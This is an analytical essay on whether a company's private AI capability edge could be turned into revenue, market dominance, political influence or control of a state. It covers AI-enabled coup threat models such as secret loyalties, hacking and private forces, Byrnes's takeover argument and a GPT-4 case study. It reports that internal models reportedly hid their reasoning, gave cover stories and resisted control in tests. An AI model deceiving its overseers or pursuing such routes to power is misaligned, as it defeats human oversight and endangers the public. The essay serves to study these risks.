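# Bottlenecks in converting a private AI capability edge into real-world power

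## What is a private AI advantage, and what counts as turning it into power?

A private capability edge is the gap between the best AI that a company, or a group inside it, can use and the best AI available to everyone else. Such gaps arise routinely, because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train a model, test it and let their own staff use it before they sell access to the public, usually with safeguards that block certain uses. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, calls it internal deployment when only the developer can use a system. It warned in 2025 that the most advanced systems might only ever be deployed internally.

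Conversion is the step from holding such an edge to having money, control of assets, political influence or force. A model on a company's servers, however strong, provides none of these by itself. Using the model to build its successor does not count as conversion either. That may enlarge the edge enormously, but the company's position in the outside world stays the same until someone buys from it, invests in it, obeys it or gives way to it.

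### Who holds the edge, and against whom

The same model can give a company a large edge over one party and none over another. Ajeya Cotra observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. If two of them keep equally strong models in house, each has an edge over the public but not over the other.

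A company's edge over a state is different because a government can close the gap by buying the model or giving orders about it. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim described the White House deciding in 2026 who should get access to dangerous AI capabilities, perhaps the first decision of its kind, and complained that the administration was making up the rules as it went along. A company therefore has an edge over a state only if government agencies can neither match its AI nor requisition it in time.

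Insiders, meaning the executives and staff who can use or direct unreleased models, can also hold an edge, and a few might hold one over their own colleagues. In the spring of 2026, the edge from knowledge alone looked modest. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guessed that joining a frontier company was worth about as much to a well-connected outside researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They also thought that an ordinary technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between such a researcher and the chief executive. Their estimates exclude what a person could do with the newest models, which would give an executive who controls the computing budget the main advantage over a colleague who only knows what the models can do.

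### The gap in 2026

Long gaps between training and release have happened before. Buck and Anders recall that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. In May 2026, they believed competition had since shortened such delays, and they expected insiders' advantage to shrink further in the near term.

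Reporting from the autumn suggests the opposite. Mills (2026), in the Axios story *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had put on sale, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

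The sources are anonymous, some of them want to make a case against their own executives, and "far more powerful" isn't quantified. Still, neither company disputed the gap in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Mathematics provides evidence of the gap that does not rest on anonymous testimony. In August, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The model raised the proven minimum share of cases obeying the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, though Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. Three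 months later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis itself, discovered while working with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, with millions of lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Mills identified the model as another unreleased research version. So the gap is real at least where a computer can check the answer. Its size is harder to estimate in persuasion, management or political judgment, where answers can't be checked that way.

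The same episode shows that even one of the greatest results in the history of mathematics can bring in little money directly. The prize for settling the Riemann hypothesis is $1 million, which is negligible in the budget of Anthropic, whose model helped to find the proof. By June, investors had raised $35 billion to finance just one of the company's chip leases. The proof may well bring in customers and recruits.

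A company can also have an edge in a model it already sells if only its own staff can use the model to develop better AI, because the gains from that use compound. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* described such a case at Anthropic in June 2026. The company's researchers were automating much of their work on the next generation of AI with Fable, its newest public model, and the stronger Mythos, which was still closed to the public. Outsiders could buy Fable, but its safeguards stopped them from using it for frontier AI development. Anthropic disclosed these restrictions to users only after an outcry. It said they were meant to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead.

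In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argued on 2 December 2026 that the gap between internal and released models will widen by default. One reason is that when progress speeds up, a delay of the same number of months covers more progress. Patel also expects the delay to lengthen. Before a release, a company has to build misuse filters and user interfaces, secure its deployments with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and publicity, and train the model for chores that its own research does not require, such as designing slide decks. All of this slows down the research loop. Each release may also provoke a public or government reaction, particularly once new models start to replace whole groups of office workers, and a company can avoid that by keeping its models internal.

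Meanwhile the reward for releasing falls, because reaching superintelligence first would be worth more than extra sales of today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) highlights the passage where Patel supports this with figures from a leaked investment fund letter. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of Claude use, up from under a tenth in the first half of the year. The letter also estimates that training, experiments and this internal use take more than 70% of the company's compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that AI runs on).

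The argument rests on an investor's unaudited estimates and a forecast based on companies' incentives. Companies that still need customers to pay for their data centers have a strong reason to keep releasing models. But Patel agrees with Buck and Anders that competition is decisive in pushing companies to release models, and that a company confident of a solid lead would feel much less of that pressure. If the leaders did stop selling their best systems, the public would have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These trailed the best closed models on the market by about four months on average in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, and would trail unreleased ones by more.

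A company's edge consists of what it can use, so it depends partly on whether the company can control its models. Mills's sources described the strongest internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and said some hid their reasoning or gave cover stories for it. A company could still use such a model to prove theorems, because someone can check the proofs, but the model would be hard to rely on for any plan that requires it to do exactly what it was told.

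### What people fear from it

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most developed statement of the worry. It examines how a small group could take over a state using AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense, a level well beyond the systems of April 2025. The danger comes from what the paper calls "exclusive access" to such AI, because different parties could keep each other in check if everyone had it.

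Forethought expects access to the most capable AI to narrow, both across companies and within them. Rising costs, government centralization and AI-accelerated research could leave fewer leading projects, each further ahead of the rest. Inside a project, a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the best models on grounds of productivity, and could direct compute to favored work. Human researchers see frontier models today because they need them for their jobs, but they will no longer need that access once AI does the research. A few people might then have capabilities that nobody else knew about. When Forethought published, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. California has since required regular reports on the risks of such models, which makes this secrecy harder but still possible.

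Forethought describes four ways of staging a coup with military AI. Three of them (a flawed chain of command, secret loyalties built into the systems, and hacking) require the state to have already deployed autonomous military systems. The fourth, a rapid and secret build-up of a private force, does not. On most of these routes, then, a company's AI advantage depends on systems that someone else has bought and put into service.

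Cotra reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people will come to depend on AI. As AI gets better at finding software flaws, committing fraud, producing propaganda and steering drones, people will need AI to defend themselves against it. Suppose one company is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers at AI research. If better AI then rapidly speeds up AI research, those months could turn into a vast difference in capability, and no other AI would be good enough to defend against that company's systems. If the company sells its AI, the police and the military come to rely on a single supplier, whose models might be loyal to the chief executive. If it keeps the AI to itself, it might develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

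A company could try to turn an AI advantage into power by selling its AI or by hoarding it. A company that sells needs buyers, contracts and a government willing to trust it, and it gives up much of its secrecy. If it hoards the AI instead, it needs laboratories, materials and factories, and people or machines to work in them. Cotra says explicitly that the argument depends on a fast takeoff, meaning very rapid improvement once AI takes over AI research. A reader replied that partial or full nationalization was much more likely, in which case the state would take the advantage for itself. Cotra's preferred remedies are to require companies to offer outsiders any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both.

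### Complementary assets

Business history has a milder version of the same problem, in which someone other than the first inventor makes the money from a valuable invention. The economist David Teece gave the standard explanation in a 1986 paper, "Profiting from Technological Innovation". He points out in a revision of that paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, that know-how almost never earns a profit alone. It needs complementary assets, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service, and the owners of those assets may get most of the gains.

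Teece's main example is the CAT scanner. EMI, a British records and electronics company, invented it and brought it to the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing. EMI could provide neither and was slow to see that they mattered. General Electric and its competitor Technicare could provide both, had a reputation among hospitals, and could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on the market. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. EMI's Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

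The outcome also depended on how easily rivals could copy the invention. Teece argues that inventors have time to build or buy the assets they lack if rivals cannot copy their work, but that otherwise profits depend on who holds the scarce specialized assets. An unreleased model is hard to copy while it stays secret, but rivals may develop something as good on their own. Turning a private lead into power therefore depends on whether the lead time (the period before rivals match today's capability) exceeds the conversion time (the period needed to turn that capability into a given form of power). Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, found that those who develop general-purpose technologies typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value.

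The analogy is limited, however, because EMI's scanner could not train hospital technicians or plan a sales campaign, while a sufficiently advanced model might do much of the work of supplying its own complements. Most of the disagreement about conversion is about how much of that work it could do. Teece's cases also concern the division of profits under settled law, so we can learn little from them about force.

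For an AI company, these assets are roughly six inputs. It needs compute to train models and to run enough copies of them to matter, and capital to pay for that and everything else. Distribution means the customers and sales channels through which a capability reaches people who will pay for it or come to depend on it. Physical assets are the factories, laboratories, robots and weapons needed to carry out a design in the physical world. Legal cover means licenses, contracts and enforceable property rights. EMI's market shrank in 1977 partly because the Carter administration began requiring federal approval for purchases of expensive machines like scanners. The last input is human cooperation, from the engineer who keeps a data center running to the soldier who follows or refuses an order. Any of these inputs becomes a bottleneck when a shortage of it limits the result, however plentiful the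 others are.

### Four grades of power

Whether a given input is scarce depends on what the holder is trying to get, and "power" covers at least four things that need separate treatment:

1. Revenue is money from customers, or from trading and investment. The company can spend it, but customers can leave and courts can freeze accounts.
2. Market dominance means that customers and competitors have no good alternative, so that the company can set terms or shut people out.
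3. Political influence is the ability to shape what officials decide, while they keep the legal authority to decide otherwise.
4. Control of a state means commanding its officials and armed forces, with nobody left inside the country who can reverse the holder's decisions.

A company does not have to reach these grades of power in order, and success at one is weak evidence about the next. Technology companies already gain political influence without a secret model. In June 2026, the newsletter Transformer noted reports that congressional staff drafting AI legislation had taken an industry-funded trip to meet companies including Google and Nvidia. It also called the ability to decide who gets access to frontier models a new form of power. By the definitions above, that ability is market dominance, and it begins to become political influence if a government comes to depend on the supplier.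 Companies with this power were still exposed to government intervention. That same month, President Trump was proposing that the government take equity stakes in AI companies, reportedly to the surprise of the people running them.

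## Why might greater intelligence achieve little on its own?

A company with far better AI than anyone else may soon find that it is short of something else. The skeptical argument about conversion generalizes that suspicion:

1. Every grade of power takes thinking plus several other inputs, from compute and capital to human cooperation.
2. Better AI directly multiplies only the thinking.
3. Extra thinking is a poor substitute for the other inputs.
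4. Therefore, past some point, the scarce inputs set the pace and more intelligence adds little.

Hardly anyone disputes that power requires several inputs. People who think greater intelligence could still achieve a lot usually argue that AI would gain more of the other inputs by earning money, inventing things or persuading people, or that intelligence can replace those inputs better than skeptics suppose. Some simple mathematics shows how much the outcome depends on these claims.

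### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the simplest case in 1967, while considering how much faster a program could run on many processors at once. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project needs 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for laboratory results, an AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 19. Even an AI that thinks instantly would have to wait 10 days for the results, so the project can get at most ten times faster.

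Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to AI-assisted work, cites John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that people can use faster machines to tackle bigger problems. With an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, the team could keep its 100-day schedule and do 90,000 days' worth of thinking. The extra thinking might let the team learn as much from one laboratory result as it used to learn from fifty, or it might make no difference.

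Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a·L^r + (1−a)·K^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the output, or whatever result the company wants. L is the amount of thinking, K is the amount of everything else, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to thinking. The parameter r sets how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1, thinking can fully replace everything else. As r falls toward minus infinity, the two become useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r), which rises with r.

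Suppose a = 0.5 and K = 1, and the company raises L from 1 to 1,000. Output starts at 1 and ends as follows.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.43 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0 (as a limit) | 1 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 266 | no ceiling |

So the same thousandfold gain in thinking achieves very little if r is well below zero and transforms the outcome if r is well above it. The dispute over how far a capability edge converts into power is largely about r, though few participants put it that way. The same dispute arises within AI research, where a shortage of compute for experiments could cancel much of the benefit of better automated researchers, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains.

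The formula also implies that when thinking is abundant, whoever controls the scarce input can charge a high price for it. With r = −1 and L already at 1,000, doubling L again barely changes output, but doubling K raises it from 2 to nearly 4. Teece reached the same conclusion about complementary assets by a different argument.

### What the measurements show

The measurements that exist favor the skeptics. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the US economy as a chain of essential tasks, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. They treat the elasticity between labor and capital as an upper bound on this figure, and recent estimates of it run from about 0.3 to 0.7, the range covered by the first three rows of the table.

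Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times more transistors than computers had in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Meanwhile, the share of US business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as one would expect if computing had become very abundant but could not replace much else.

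The share of tasks that AI can do also limits output. If AI performs a share α of all tasks in unlimited quantity and people move to the rest, output can rise by at most a factor of (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives this bound for research work. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is about 10 when σ is near zero, as in Amdahl's law, and about 27 when σ is 0.3. Automating the last few tasks raises the limit far more than automating the many before them. With σ still at 0.3, going from 90% to 99% raises it from about 27 to about 720, and at 100% there is no limit.

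Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in their simulations. Annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Even if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth doesn't explode until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this one idea. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), however, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation may arrive sooner and spread more widely than Jones allows.

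There are good reasons not to carry these numbers straight over to a private AI company. They describe labor and capital across whole industries over decades. Nobody has measured how well thinking substitutes for a regulator's permission or a general's loyalty. The elasticity is not a constant of nature either, since inventors spend much of their time finding ways around scarce inputs. Jones and Tonetti's own history bears this out. They calculate that if machines had stayed confined to the tasks they performed in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in American business between then and 2023 would have vanished. Most progress came from moving machines into new tasks, in other words from removing weak links. It took seven decades, but people were doing the inventing. (The calculation is shaky in places: the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks had become automated in which year, a step they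 call heroic.)

A company also needs much less than an economy does. A technology that doubled the output of one large industry would be a modest gain for the whole economy, but it could make its sole owner extraordinarily rich. The world's stock of factories is roughly fixed in the short run, but a single company can buy a larger share of it. The company's K therefore depends on what it can pay and on who is willing to sell.

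### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. They use medicine as an example. Even if AI makes drugs easy to discover, clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks, so a cure can take most of the usual time to reach patients.

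*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes four stages: inventing AI methods, building products with them, deciding to use those products, and spreading them through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so the transformative effects are decades away.

Greater intelligence might find substitutes for whatever is slow, but those substitutes can require other scarce inputs, such as the cooperation of officials. In medicine, better simulations might replace some trials, and better-designed regulators might approve the rest sooner. Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this, and complain that people identify a bottleneck and stop there instead of asking how to loosen it. But a simulation speeds up medicine only once a regulator agrees to accept its results, and improving the simulation does not automatically secure that agreement.

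Their view is hard to apply to a private edge mainly because it concerns society as a whole. Slow institutions do little to stop a company from getting rich, since it can earn vast sums from customers who can use its product now while most of the economy carries on as before. They are a serious obstacle to taking control of a state, because thousands of officials would quickly have to start obeying somebody new.

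Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research in 2026, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, a lead in mathematics may not carry over to political strategy. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve, and this result may not last long.

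### One genius and a society

Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, questions in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) whether intelligence was ever the main source of human power. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean because of what countless people discovered, built and organized. Even among people living at the same time, greater intelligence alone seems to achieve surprisingly little. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. By the estimates Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

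Grace adds that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Forecasting the weather very far ahead may never be possible, because small uncertainties grow too fast. In contests, the other side's improvements cancel much of the gain, as when brilliant prosecutors face brilliant defense lawyers or people learn to resist better advertisements.

This argument works well against the idea that one machine somewhat smarter than a person could outdo civilization. It is much weaker against a data center full of such machines, as Grace recognizes. Grace writes that AI systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million civilizations probably could. Between those extremes, the answer depends on the quantity of AI, which a company's compute largely determines. Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better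 than people at absorbing existing knowledge and coordinating with one another, the same advantages that societies have according to the argument.

Several of Grace's other points concern AI systems acting for themselves, which might lack legal rights, money and people's trust. Insiders have all three to some degree. A chief executive can sign contracts, own shares, hire staff and meet ministers, so much of the objection would not apply to a model that obeyed such a person.

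But Grace also argues that machines should be compared with people using the best AI tools available to them, since those are the people the machines would have to outdo. This argument is stronger for insiders, because a company's rivals, customers and regulators can all use public models. The insiders' edge over those models therefore has to outweigh the other side's money, allies and legal authority.

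### Buying and persuading

Suppose a company's AI does nearly all office work better and more cheaply than people do. In a few years, the company could take over software, call centers and most of the media, and collect trillions of dollars. After that, its progress slows. Owning newspapers gives it less political control than it hoped for, because audiences who dislike the coverage go elsewhere. It buys large institutions, but their managers learn to hit its targets without doing what it wants. If it replaces the managers with copies of its AI, the copies become less alike as they learn from different experiences, unless the company stops them from learning. People notice and begin refusing to cooperate. Developing new machines still requires physical experiments, and there are too few robots to replace the workforce.

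The story is weak evidence. The company gets stuck because management and experimentation stay hard even for an AI that is better than any manager or scientist. That assumption may be right, but someone who thinks intelligence would solve those problems has no reason to accept it. The story is useful mainly as a list of things to check.

History offers some support for the skeptics' assumption. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but scientific progress has not obviously sped up. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, even though many clever engineers worked on it. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through their personal presence and their victories, and an AI that communicates through a screen would struggle to do the same.

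None of these precedents is decisive. The growing number of papers may mean that each new discovery takes more effort than the last, in which case science lacks effort, which AI could supply in huge amounts. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a machine can sometimes replace years of laboratory measurement. The F-35 is better evidence that intelligence alone achieves little, since much of its development time went to building and testing, but an aircraft program that answers to a government also loses years to reviews and changing requirements. Where charisma matters, insiders can appear in public themselves and use the AI to write their speeches.

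A company that cannot find a substitute for an input may still be able to buy it. This works best for things already on sale, such as chips, engineers and factory space. It works less well as the buyer gets bigger, because prices rise and sellers start to wonder what the purchases are for. Suspicion can also limit persuasion. An AI might be far better than any human at winning over a stranger, but someone who knows such an AI is involved can hang up, ask colleagues for advice or consult another AI. A bank or court can also freeze the company's money without listening to its arguments.

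### Only one route has to work

A more abstract reply doesn't depend on any particular scheme. The skeptic has to show that every route to power is blocked, because the power-seeker needs only one open route. If there were ten routes, each with an independent 90% chance of being closed, the chance that at least one was open would be about 65%.

That result depends mostly on the assumption that the routes are independent. If the same obstacle closed all ten together, the probability would be back to 10%. Real routes do share obstacles, since nearly all of them use the same data centers, bank accounts and few thousand employees, and the same government is watching. So a long list of imaginative schemes is less alarming than it looks unless some of them avoid the shared bottlenecks. Skeptics make the opposite mistake when they refute one scheme, usually the most fanciful, and treat the rest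 as refuted too.

Jones similarly uses the weak-link model to argue that weak links may speed up the risks of AI as well as slow its benefits. If output depends on the weakest link in a chain, damaging a single link can do great harm. Jones gives the example of someone misusing an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system.

This is a serious point about harm, but it only partly applies to power. Someone who wrecks a payment network gains neither revenue nor the obedience of the people who relied on it. Threatening to wreck it might extract concessions for a while, but would also show the authorities whom to stop. Running a country requires most of the links to hold and to work for the person in charge.

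### If intelligence removes the bottlenecks itself

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) presents a strong version of the case against the skeptics. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a new kind of AI that learns roughly as the human brain does and differs greatly from today's large language models. Byrnes thinks that once this AI can do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. In this view, the AI might run at human level on something like a single gaming graphics card.

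According to Byrnes, economists assume that people must do research to fit AI to each new job, and most AI researchers reply that other AIs will do the fitting. Byrnes says no fitting will be necessary. Billions of people share basically one brain design, and anyone who wants to learn industrial design just learns it. A person can learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. An AI with the same general ability would likewise learn skills as it needed them. Elsewhere, in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes complains that the words "labor" and "capital" mislead economists about such an AI. A commenter replied that the real disagreement was over whether superintelligence is plausible within the next decade or so.

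Byrnes then considers how much "free energy" such an AI could exploit, meaning opportunities that nobody has yet taken, such as profitable trades, poorly secured chips, and people open to manipulation. The amount depends on who is looking, so an environment that offers nothing to a human or a mediocre AI might offer a great deal to a superintelligence. Releasing weaker systems first would not use it up. Byrnes concludes that some AI will almost unavoidably get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including states.

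This argument is persuasive if its premises about speed and compute hold, but they have become harder to accept. Byrnes expected language models to remain everyday productivity aids, like code editors, and used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that could stay unsolved despite large rewards. Alpöge has since found a proof with Claude, a language model. The proof does not rule out a better kind of AI, and it does not meet Byrnes's test, which is building a large company without human help. But it suggests that very powerful AI may come from the large, expensive data centers that Byrnes's scenario leaves out.

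A commenter on the essay raises a related objection. Early versions of any new method would be inefficient, so they would first become useful on huge clusters of chips, probably in combination with existing techniques. The commenter estimates from AlphaZero, a system that taught itself to play Go, that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes perhaps 30 to 300 times more computation. If so, compute would become scarce again just as the AI began to surpass skilled humans.

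Byrnes also challenges anyone who expects gradual progress to name the ingredient that will hold it back, since at least one must be hard to get. That is a reasonable challenge about AI development. For converting AI capability into real-world power, skeptics can name several, including clinical trials, factory construction and the consent of people who are free to refuse. Calling these "free energy" assumes that a superintelligence could take them, which skeptics dispute.

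Even if Byrnes is right, the insiders may gain nothing. Without a conceptual breakthrough, Byrnes expects this kind of AI to be deceptive and indifferent to whether its users live or die, in which case the AI itself would hold the power. A few executives would hold it only if the AI could remove the bottlenecks and still obeyed them.

Whoever held an AI capability edge would also have to be willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how one actor might come to dominate all others, counts political will as part of the advantage and illustrates this with the early Cold War. For some years, only the United States had both atomic weapons and a practical means of delivering them. Everyone knew that the Soviet Union would catch up, and some senior officers argued for attacking first, but no president would give the order.

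## What did OpenAI gain from its GPT-4 lead between 2022 and 2024?

When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the model was clearly better than anything the public could use. The company kept it private for about seven months, then sold access to it for roughly another year before a rival's model matched it. Lawsuits and leaked accounts have since revealed much of what happened in private, making this one of the best-documented cases of a private capability edge. It is also a reasonable test of the skeptical argument, because we can compare what OpenAI obtained before anyone could buy the model with what it obtained afterwards.

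### When the lead began and ended

The August date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model. That same month, the company began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behavior. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, but it ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023, after what Fortune (2023) described as six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. The private period ended slightly earlier, in February, when Microsoft gave some users of its Bing search engine access to a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-4.

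The end of the lead is harder to date. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and said it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, but the public could not use it until February 2024. The best-known independent comparison was Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Versions of GPT-4 led its ranking from May 2023, when the site added the model, until 26 March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed them, as ForkLog reported. Willison (2024), a software developer who follows language models closely, said everyone else had needed a year to catch up.

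Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by only two points in the Chatbot Arena, 1253 to 1251, according to MSPoweruser's *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking*. On the site's scale, which is borrowed from chess, a two-point lead means that the higher-rated model should win about 50.3% of the votes. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) recorded that an updated GPT-4 was back in first place by 12 April, though Claude kept its lead on long inputs. In July Meta released Llama 3.1, a model of roughly the same class that anyone could download. So nobody decisively overtook OpenAI in the spring of 2024, but it no longer had a public model that others couldn't match.

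That gives a public lead of about twelve months, from GPT-4's release to the first model that users rated as highly. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training gives nineteen months, but this overstates the gap, since Anthropic also had its model for some time before releasing it. The ranking also covers only released models. By Buck and Anders's figure, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, which implies that it already had o1, or an early version, when Claude 3 Opus drew level with GPT-4. OpenAI's private lead may therefore have lasted longer than its public one.

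### What the private months brought in

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI said in the launch announcement that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation and only showed on harder tasks. It also said its staff had been using GPT-4 with great impact on support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate the output of other AI systems, but it gave no figures. OpenAI had only about 300 employees at the time, so even a large productivity gain would have been minor compared with what followed.

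The accounts show no sales from the private model. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports internal projections of just under $30 million in revenue and a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022. The revenue came mainly from software developers, who paid to use OpenAI's older models.

The private GPT-4 helped OpenAI impress an investor, Microsoft. In August 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the model to a dinner at Bill Gates's house, where Gates, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and two other Microsoft executives took turns trying to stump it. Axios' *Microsoft executive VP bets big on AI* (2025) recounts the evening through one of the guests, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business. GPT-4 handled a college-level biology test Gates had set. Gates then asked it to act as a doctor explaining a diagnosis to the parents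 of a sick child, and its tactful answer astonished the room. However, Nadella later said in an interview reported by OnMSFT that GPT-4's translation of Persian poetry led him to go all in.

Talks about an investment of as much as $10 billion began that summer, and Microsoft completed the deal in January 2023. It's tempting to credit the private demonstrations with the whole sum, but the record is more complicated. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019 and up to $2 billion in 2021, before GPT-4 existed. It also wanted to see customers. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, found that a revenue target of $100 million was the goal people inside OpenAI cited most often in 2022. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had called the target important for securing Microsoft's continued investment. (The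 exhibits are a partial record that Musk's lawyers chose to support his case, though Murati's notes date from the time.)

If the target meant sales in 2022, OpenAI missed it by a wide margin and Microsoft invested anyway, so Microsoft must have had another reason. The two candidates are the private GPT-4 and the public success of ChatGPT, which was two months old and still free when the deal closed. The timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

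Even so, the episode suggests that a capability can be worth something to its owner before release. OpenAI showed an unreleased model in confidence to Microsoft, which had billions to invest, and the demonstration made a deep impression. But Microsoft was unusually easy to persuade because it had worked with OpenAI since 2016, had engineers who could judge the model, and expected to sell products built on it. There is no evidence in the record that it would have paid the same for a model that was going to stay secret.

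### What release brought in

OpenAI's largest burst of growth began with a weaker model than GPT-4. Running on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million within two months. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have foreseen this, despite having had GPT-4 for months. Early testers had been unsure what to talk to the chatbot about, and Brockman told Kahn he hadn't known whether the release would work. Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

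In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had six million daily users, which was all its servers could handle, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. On 1 February OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly tops $1.6B* (2024) dates the rapid growth in sales to that launch, which came about six weeks before subscribers could use GPT-4.

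GPT-4 then gave people a much better reason to subscribe, since only paying users got it in ChatGPT. OpenAI capped subscribers' use of it and put developers on a waiting list, because it again expected to run short of computing capacity. Annualized revenue, meaning the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, reached about $1 billion by the summer of 2023 and $3.4 billion by mid-2024, according to Quartz. OpenAI had already had GPT-4 for months when it forecast revenue of $200 million for all of 2023.

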